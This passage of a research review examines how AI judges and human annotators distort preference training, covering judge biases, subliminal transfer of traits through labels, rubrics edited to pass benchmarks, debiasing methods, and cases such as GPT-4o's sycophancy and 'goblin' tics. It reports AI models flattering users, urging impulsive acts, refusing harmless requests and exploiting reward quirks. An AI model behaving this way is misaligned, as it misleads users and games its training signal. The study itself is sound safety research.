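The standard of equality is rough, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. The subtraction is also unlikely to fully remove general preferences, such as a preference for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will choose its own answers more often, whereas in the pairs by other models the longer answer is the designated one only about half the time. Some of the 31 points may therefore reflect a preference for length or layout.

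Having the judge choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the strongly biased models.

### Which biases reach the policy

Position bias does little harm if the developer randomises the order in which the answers appear. If a judge picks by position on 40% of pairs, its labels are then as noisy as if 20% had been flipped at random, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging removes most of the remaining error but doubles the number of calls to the judge. A fixed order is more dangerous. If a dataset always lists the newer model's answer first, a judge that prefers the first position will favour the newer model.

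Swapping the order of the answers does not correct a judge's bias towards longer ones, because order doesn't affect length. The labels still favour longer answers, and stronger optimisation amplifies this bias. Saito and colleagues expected this to make policies wordy but did not train one. Lee and colleagues' policies wrote longer summaries whether they were trained on AI or human labels, so it is unclear how much the AI judge itself contributed.

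Saito and colleagues argue that self-preference matters little in RLAIF because the same model writes both answers. When it does, the judge can't favour either answer for its authorship, but some answers will still resemble the judge's style more than others. Many public datasets also mix answers from several models, which means a judge can favour its own answers or those of related models.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used the probability that a judge assigned to each piece of text as the reward, which is close to a pure measure of how much the text looks like the judge's own. When the judge was the same model as the policy, the scores were almost identical to the policy's own probabilities (a correlation of 0.98 or more). Training made the policy's typical outputs more common and its rare ones rarer. A judge that writes a verdict would presumably have a weaker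 effect, since it also considers quality.

Relatedness between models also distorts the assessment of a trained policy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines what happens when one model writes training data and a related model later evaluates the student trained on that data. It counts two models as related if they are the same model, one descends from the other, or they belong to the same family. Across several models and benchmarks, judges generally favoured students of related models.

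This affects how to read several training experiments. Hahm and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned their model on text written by GPT-4.1-mini, then used GPT-4.1 both to label the model's answers and to measure the final quality. The problem could affect their win rates, but not their count of the word "AI", which needs no judge.

### Traits that travel through labels

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger form of transfer, which they call subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers never mentioned the animal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) adds a sensible control, measuring the probability of the animal's name on unrelated prompts such as arithmetic to check whether training has made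 the word more likely everywhere.

In that design the biased model writes the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone are enough, using copies of Qwen2.5 7B as student and judge:

1. The neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt.
2. The judge computed how probable each list was under an instruction to love cats, and again under a neutral instruction.
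3. The list whose probability the cat instruction raised most became the preferred answer, and the one it raised least became the rejected answer.
4. The student trained on these pairs with DPO, and then answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal.

The student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 points on the paper's scale compared with a control, and fell by 7.9 when the researchers reversed the labels. For lions the changes were +9.5 and −3.7, and for pandas only +0.3 and −1.1. The reversal is convincing evidence that the labels caused the changes, because the text stayed the same. However, the judge had more influence than an ordinary annotator, since it also chose which two of the five lists to pair.

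The abstract says the transfer strengthens over repeated rounds. This held when the student trained directly on the preferred lists, but with DPO the gap between normal and reversed labels shrank for all three animals. For cats, it fell from 13.3 points to 8.2.

More important for practice, the effect became erratic when the judge gave its verdict in writing. When the judge had only the cat instruction, the student trained on reversed labels favoured cats more on every question, the opposite of the expected result. When the judge had acquired its bias through training, the effect went in the expected direction for lions and pandas but not for cats. Magistrali and colleagues report error estimates across 50 questions, not across repeated training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of this inconsistency.

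Kim and Choi adapted the test to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Small Llama and Qwen models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge with a preference for, for example, elephants. A second run started from the same weights but used a judge that preferred tigers, so the difference between the two runs isolates the effect of the judge's preferred animal.

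After correction for multiple testing, 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animal pair showed transfer. The ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the runs by 2% to 18%. The animal that the model named changed in only two of the twelve combinations tested, which could be chance.

In two combinations, Kim and Choi then replaced the reward with the average of both judges' scores. The policies moved just as far from their starting point, but the transfer disappeared, so the difference between the judges must have caused the transfer. Replacing the scores with ranks, also tested in two combinations, made no detectable difference. The order of the answers, which is all that a preference label records, can therefore carry the trait.

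Their explanation has the same form as Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem. The judge's preference for elephants slightly changes the probabilities it assigns to lists, for instance by favouring syllables that share letters with "elephant". The student's preference shifts only if reinforcing those same lists also raises its own probability of "elephant". This is often the case when the judge and student are copies of one model.

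Transfer was rare with other judges. When the judge came from the other model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations. They also detected none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, even when judge and student belonged to the same family. These judges' scores did reflect the animal, but the preference affected different lists than it did with the student's own judge (the correlation was at most 0.12). Kim and Choi stress that failing to detect an effect does not prove its absence.

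A repeat of the experiment used judges told to prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of twelve combinations showed transfer at the end of training, four towards the judge's preference and two away from it. The worrying case is a model that scores its own answers, so a fairly simple precaution is to use a judge that is not a copy of the policy.

### Edited rubrics

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels on a benchmark. Ding and colleagues show that a rubric can pass this check and still produce bad labels elsewhere. They rewrote the criteria for Qwen3-14B so that its accuracy held steady on one dataset and fell on another. The edits shifted emphasis among reasonable criteria, for instance towards brevity or refusing when in doubt.

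| Benchmark and target data | Accuracy on the benchmark | Accuracy on the target | Drop on the target with a vote of three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% to 73.2% | 61.9% to 52.4% | 5.8 points |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% to 72.1% | 59.1% to 54.5% | 4.1 points |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% to 70.6% | 82.6% to 54.7% | 25.7 points |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% to 69.1% | 69.8% to 62.7% | 7.0 points |

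Reading the edited rubrics would not have exposed the problem, since both AI evaluators and people tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons. The edited rubrics also lowered accuracy on the target data when Gemma 3 27B or DeepSeek-V3 applied them, so a vote of three judges recovered little accuracy. Requiring good results on a second benchmark helped in three of the four cases but did not reduce the largest drop.

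Ding and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on labels from each rubric. On the target data, the policy trained with the edited rubric beat the policy trained with the original in 40.2% of comparisons on Ultra-Real and 41.7% on Anthropic-SafeRLHF. In their examples, one policy had learned to give one-word answers and another refused harmless requests.

With the edited rubric, the labels on Ultra-Real were only 52.4% accurate, which is close to chance. Such labels contain little information about what people want, so the policy may have lost mainly because it learned nothing useful.

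The results on the benchmark data are harder to dismiss, because the judge had stayed accurate there and policies trained only on those labels still lost, winning 43.1% and 33.7% of comparisons. Accuracy measures how often a judge is wrong, but not which answers its errors favour. Suppose two rubrics each produce 27% wrong labels, but one rubric's errors favour shorter and longer answers equally often, while the other's always favour the shorter answer. Both would get the same benchmark score, but only training on the second rubric's labels would make the policy terse.

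DeepSeek-V3, not people, judged the policies, and it had also written the rubric edits. A bias towards its own work would have helped the policies that lost, however, and separate reward models gave similar results.

The edits were meant to lower accuracy, but edits made without that aim can lower it too. Random rewriting reduced accuracy by 4.7 points on the Ultra-Real target and 2.4 points on SafeRLHF-RMB. One way to check for a drop is to collect human labels on the data the judge will annotate. With 500 labels, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the larger drops in the table.

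### Are human labels noisy and AI labels biased?

Human labels can be biased as well as noisy, although Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy and AI labels are consistent but biased. Human annotators typically agree on about 70% of pairs, and in public datasets they have favoured assertive answers, agreement with the user and, in Chatbot Arena, compliance with unsafe requests.

Most AI judges repeat a verdict when given the same prompt with randomness turned off, but the verdict often changes with the order of the answers, the wording of the criteria or the model. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 2,000 answers, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B chose the same summary 78% of the time,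 and that Qwen3-30B and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B agreed on 62% of dialogue pairs. Those rates are close to agreement rates between human annotators.

Pooling labels from several annotators cancels some of their individual biases, whereas a single judge applies the same bias to every pair. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the majority of three human labels raised agreement with the researchers by 5 points. In Ding and colleagues' study, a vote of three AI judges recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points of the accuracy lost because of the rubrics. The tasks were different and the AI judges shared a rubric, so the contrast is suggestive at best. Human annotators who shared a bad rubric would probably do no better.

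### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

If an AI judge's errors are systematic, a developer can estimate them from a small set of pairs that humans have also labelled, and subtract the estimate. Xia and colleagues apply this idea to DPO and call the result debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO). DPO minimises a loss, a number that is high when the policy finds the rejected answer relatively likely. DDPO minimises

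loss on the AI labels − average of *w* × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The average covers only the pairs with both labels. These pairs may contain different kinds of answers from the rest, so the weight *w* adjusts for any difference.

Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs. In 1,000 pairs labeled by both the judge and humans, the judge prefers the longer answer 61% of the time and humans prefer it 53% of the time. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate that humans would prefer the longer answer in 52% of the 100,000 pairs.

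The precision of the corrected estimate depends on how often the judge and humans disagree. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.6 for the 1,000 human labels alone. If they disagree on 40%, the error is 2.0 points, and the developer would do better to ignore the AI labels. In this example, the two methods are equally precise when the disagreement rate is about 25%, which is roughly the rate Chen and colleagues found between their three judges and people. A method that gives the correction an adjustable weight can avoid doing worse than human labels alone, but the gain is still small when disagreement is high.

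Xia and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants, DDPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most about

√(1/N) + √(ν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here *N* is the number of AI labels, *n* the number of human labels and *ν* the rate of disagreement. The proof assumes that preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, that the class of policies is not too complex and includes the ideal one, and that the human-labelled answers cover the same range as the others.

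The coverage assumption is the most fragile because the weight is a ratio of probabilities multiplied across every token in both answers. If one model gives each token 2% more probability than the other and each answer has 200 tokens, the weight is 1.02⁴⁰⁰, or about 2,750. A developer can avoid large weights by having humans label a random sample of the pairs the judge labels, which makes every weight 1.

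Their other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to those of a reference model. Its error depends on the judge's error multiplied by the error in the weights, so it is small if either is small. In theory, with plenty of AI labels, no regular estimator of that preference rate can be more precise. This result requires the judge's probabilities to approach the human ones as the data grows, so it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias. DIPO also needs new answers throughout training, so it takes more computation to run.

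In the main DDPO experiments, 20% of pairs had correct labels, and the researchers randomly flipped 40% of the remaining labels. The table shows win rates against the starting model for film reviews and against the dataset's own answers for the next two tasks. The models generated their answers with little randomness.

| Task | Ordinary DPO on the mixture | DDPO | DPO on correct labels only, all pairs |
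|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, labels from a weak and a strong AI model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO came close to the result with fully correct labels, but the first three rows test it on random noise, not on the bias that DDPO is meant to remove. Xia and colleagues also do not report a run trained on only the correct 20% of the data, which might have done just as well. With 40% of labels flipped, the margin between two answers shrinks to a fifth of its size, so it takes about 25 of these noisy labels to match one correct label. The noisy 80% of the data therefore added about as much information as correct labels for another 3% would have.

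The last row is more realistic because Qwen3-1.7B made its own mistakes, but Qwen3-30B both stood in for the humans and judged the final policies. A similar test of DIPO on summaries used gpt-oss-20b as the stand-in and Qwen3-30B as the cheap judge. The win rate rose only from 77.6% to 79.0%, while training on the stand-in's labels throughout reached 84.3%. When the answers were more random, an existing method without the correction had a higher win rate than DIPO (74.6% versus 67.8%).

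Both methods treat the human label as correct, so they can remove a judge's bias toward long or flattering answers only to the extent that it exceeds the human annotators' own. They also correct common errors better than rare ones. If a judge goes wrong only on a topic that makes up 2% of prompts, a sample of 1,000 human labels contains about 20 relevant pairs, too few to estimate the error with any confidence.

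## Distortions traced in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' ratings, but has not published anything that isolates their effect.

### The GPT-4o update

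OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the withdrawal, and gave more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI combines several reward signals in its reinforcement learning. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own before OpenAI combined them.

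Before the launch, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the users' response and launched the model.

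That live comparison was a poor check on the new reward because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings could be expected to do well on it whether or not it flattered users.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

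OpenAI knows this sequence from its own records, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. In its first account, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its second, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

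A calculation shows how changes that look harmless separately could do this. Suppose the original reward scores agreeing answers 0.3 below corrections, and each of three changes raises their relative score by 0.12. If 30% of the base policy's answers agree with a false belief and *s* is 5, training without the changes lowers that share to 9%. With any one change the share is 15%, so the model is still less sycophantic than the base policy, but with all three it is 37%.

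OpenAI would have to test the explanation by training the same model without the ratings signal, then without each of the other changes, and measuring sycophancy each time. Neither account reports such a test or gives a rate of sycophancy before and after the update. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because the first account says OpenAI already used thumbs ratings to teach its models.

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. It planned to let some volunteers try models before release.

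### Goblins

The first account also promised users a choice of default personalities. OpenAI later offered one called "Nerdy", which led to a stranger habit, described in the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as ChatGPT's other responses did.

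The instruction to use playful language in the Nerdy system prompt explained part of the pattern. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers that mentioned the creatures higher.

That comparison connects the habit to a particular reward much more directly than the GPT-4o accounts do. As with the word "AI" in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, it does not show whether the reward favoured the word itself or the writing around it, which here was playful. OpenAI could find out by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary noun and scoring the answers again. The company also does not say whether people or an AI judge supplied the Nerdy scores, so the case is evidence about rewards in general but provides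 little evidence about annotators.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI suggests that the model wrote more answers with goblins, some of those answers became examples for later fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

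OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. This drop is weak evidence that the reward caused the mentions. Responses from the Nerdy personality contained two-thirds of them, so removing it would have lowered the total whatever the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality and mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

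For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. Results from a model trained this way would be the best test of the explanation, but the account includes none.

### "Delve" and the annotators' English

Another verbal habit has been attributed to the annotators' own English. In 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern wrote that ChatGPT overused "delve" because workers in Africa had helped to train it, and that the word was much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (Ugwuanyi, 2026) describes how this explanation spread and how Nigerians and others objected to being taken for machines because they used ordinary words they had learned at school.

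The explanation is correct only if "delve" is more common in the annotators' English and the annotators prefer answers that contain such words.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) studied 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had recently become much more common in scientific abstracts. They used the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from different countries, to test whether these words were especially common in any one variety of English, and found no sign that they were.

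The corpus is too small to settle the matter for a rare word. It has about a million words of text for most varieties, and in the news sources that Ugwuanyi checked, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words between 2018 and 2022. A variety that used the phrase twice as often would average about three examples instead of one or two, and chance could easily produce that difference.

In the large corpus of online news that Ugwuanyi uses, the phrase is most common in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana are not at the top. He concludes that the corpus does not support Hern. But Hern compared Nigeria only with England and the United States, and Nigeria could rank above both without being near the top. Hern also wrote about business English, which may differ from news. Use of the phrase nearly tripled in 2023,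 so if the ranking includes recent years, it may partly reflect where journalists use chatbots.

### Do annotators prefer the overused words?

In the same paper, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts for the same study, one with the overused words and one without. The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without them, but the difference could be due to chance. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward also suspect that forcing ChatGPT to use particular words made the abstracts worse.

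*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, one from before and one from after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Both versions continued the same 9,853 medical abstracts. The assistant used "underscore" 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model, and "nuanced" 51.4 times, compared with 0.6. Of 32 words that earlier research had identified as overused by chatbots, 28 were more common in the assistant's text.

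Something in that later training therefore makes these words more common. DPO on preference labels could be the cause, but the assistant also went through safety training and instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward consider instruction tuning an unlikely cause.

The researchers then had the assistant write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, and picked 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but differed greatly in how many of the favoured words they contained. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is an official or widely used language, 90% of them in Africa. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

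Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% preference as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. Their second analysis accounts for repeated choices by the same people and on the same pairs. It gives the same estimate but tests it against zero instead of 50%, the figure for no preference. The reported results imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. If there were no preference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight.

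Even a real preference of this size would explain only part of the overuse. At *s* = 10, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. "Underscore" became 29 times as common, which would need an *s* of about 35 even if each use of the word carried the full preference, and in the study that preference was spread over all the favoured words in an abstract. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase.

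The experiment also provides little evidence about dialect, because it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the participants' age or the task itself could explain their choices. People skimming an unfamiliar abstract may take a scholarly word as a sign of quality, wherever they grew up. The experiment left out "delve" because too many people now recognise it.

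Juzek and Ward removed 158 of the 400 participants for failing attention checks, such as a sentence in the middle of the text telling them which button to click. These participants were earning the equivalent of $15 an hour on Prolific, so decent pay did not guarantee careful reading. A labelling company that dismisses careless workers might do better than a one-off study, but one that does not check for them would pay for many labels that contain little information.

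### Other explanations for verbal habits

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, had GPT-4.1-mini complete news sentences in 34 languages and compared its endings with the originals. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 languages, and nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20. If this overuse came from the vocabulary of African English, it should appear mainly in English.

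This makes an explanation based on one dialect less likely, though a model could learn a preference from English labels and carry it into other languages. Juzek compared the model with human writers rather than with its base version, so the study does not show at which stage of training the preference arose.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the sentence pattern "it's not X, it's Y". It suggests that models may have learned the pattern partly from advertising copy and motivational posts on the web, though it notes that this has not been measured. It considers human feedback the more important source, but states that this is an inference from research on single words.

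The Mandarin version of the pattern has more direct evidence. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that five recent commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as human writers did. They classed 52.8% of 307 uses as correct but unnecessary, for example because nobody had suggested the idea being rejected. The share was 33.3% among human writers, but this comparison is rough because there were only 33 human examples.

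They then reordered the sentences to read "Y, not X", which keeps the content, and scored both versions with five public reward models. Where the pattern was unnecessary, three of the five scored the original higher in 68% to 77% of cases, excluding ties. The fourth preferred the original less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. Two AI judges also leaned towards the original, one only slightly, and each judge's lean was about the same whether or not the context called for a correction.

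Reward models and AI judges could therefore spread a verbal habit that didn't come from any annotator's dialect. The habit appeared 14.7% more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones in one public preference dataset, and 26.5% more often in another. It became more common after supervised fine-tuning in five families of open models, and increased again after DPO in the two families that had a DPO version.

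But 10 of the 12 open models that Peng and colleagues tested used the pattern at most about half as often as the human writers. Public training data of this kind makes the pattern more frequent, but not close to the level of the commercial models. The pattern is so common in those models because of something in training data that outsiders have not seen.

### Choosing models by public vote

Developers can also deliberately tailor models to annotators' tastes. Companies have a commercial reason to top the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a small group of providers test several models privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most in the period studied.

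In the paper's simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the leaderboard's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. The researchers also submitted several private variants to the real site and report that submitting more of them gave an advantage, even when the models were identical.

Luck explains only a small part of a 100-point gain. If 10 identical models each received 3,000 votes against equal opponents, the best would score about 10 points too high on average. The rest of the gain requires real differences in how voters rate the variants. Choosing among those variants is best-of-*N* selection applied to whole models, with the public as the reward model.

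The effect on users depends on which variant the company then releases. If it releases the winner, users get a model chosen partly for traits that sway voters, which in Movva and colleagues' analysis included jokes, informal language and compliance with unsafe requests. If it releases a different variant, the ranking misleads the public, but the votes have not shaped the product. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the related concern that developers may fit models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

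The site's rules allowed private testing, so the practice was not fraud, and choosing a favourable result does not involve a single false vote.

### How deliberate manipulation would come to light

OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o's flattery and its models' references to goblins do not mention anyone manipulating the training data. Sincere ratings from people who enjoy agreement could produce the flattery, and a reward for playfulness could produce the goblin references. Outsiders who saw only the finished models could not have distinguished either from sabotage.

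To identify an annotator who deliberately changed a released model, a developer would need to trace the behaviour to a reward, the reward to the labels behind it, and the labels to the accounts that supplied them, for instance by retraining without those accounts' labels. The developer would also need separate evidence of intent, such as messages between the people involved, a confession, or a group of new accounts that all rated one topic the same way.

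Only the developer, or an investigator with access to its records, could carry out most of these steps. A developer that found such a case would also have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would embarrass it and could teach others the method. An outsider would be more likely to hear of it from a participant, a former employee or a court case than from the developer.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

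The published cases are a skewed sample. People notice mentions of goblins because they are funny and flattery because it is embarrassing, but probably no one would investigate a model that writes answers 10% too long. Counting known cases therefore doesn't show how often labels distort released models or which distortions are most common.

Each case also concerns one company's models, with no matching model trained on different labels for comparison. OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update. Only OpenAI could examine the rewards and data, and it decided which figures to publish. Its accounts include unflattering details, such as the decision to launch despite the testers' doubts, which makes them more credible but no easier to verify.

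Open models allow better checks. The Allen Institute for AI releases the training data for its OLMo models, along with versions saved at different stages. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) used these to test prompts that use roleplay to obtain harmful answers. The model complied 39.3% of the time before DPO and 70.0% afterwards. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat that measurement, remove suspect preference pairs and retrain the model, whereas only OpenAI can do this for ChatGPT.
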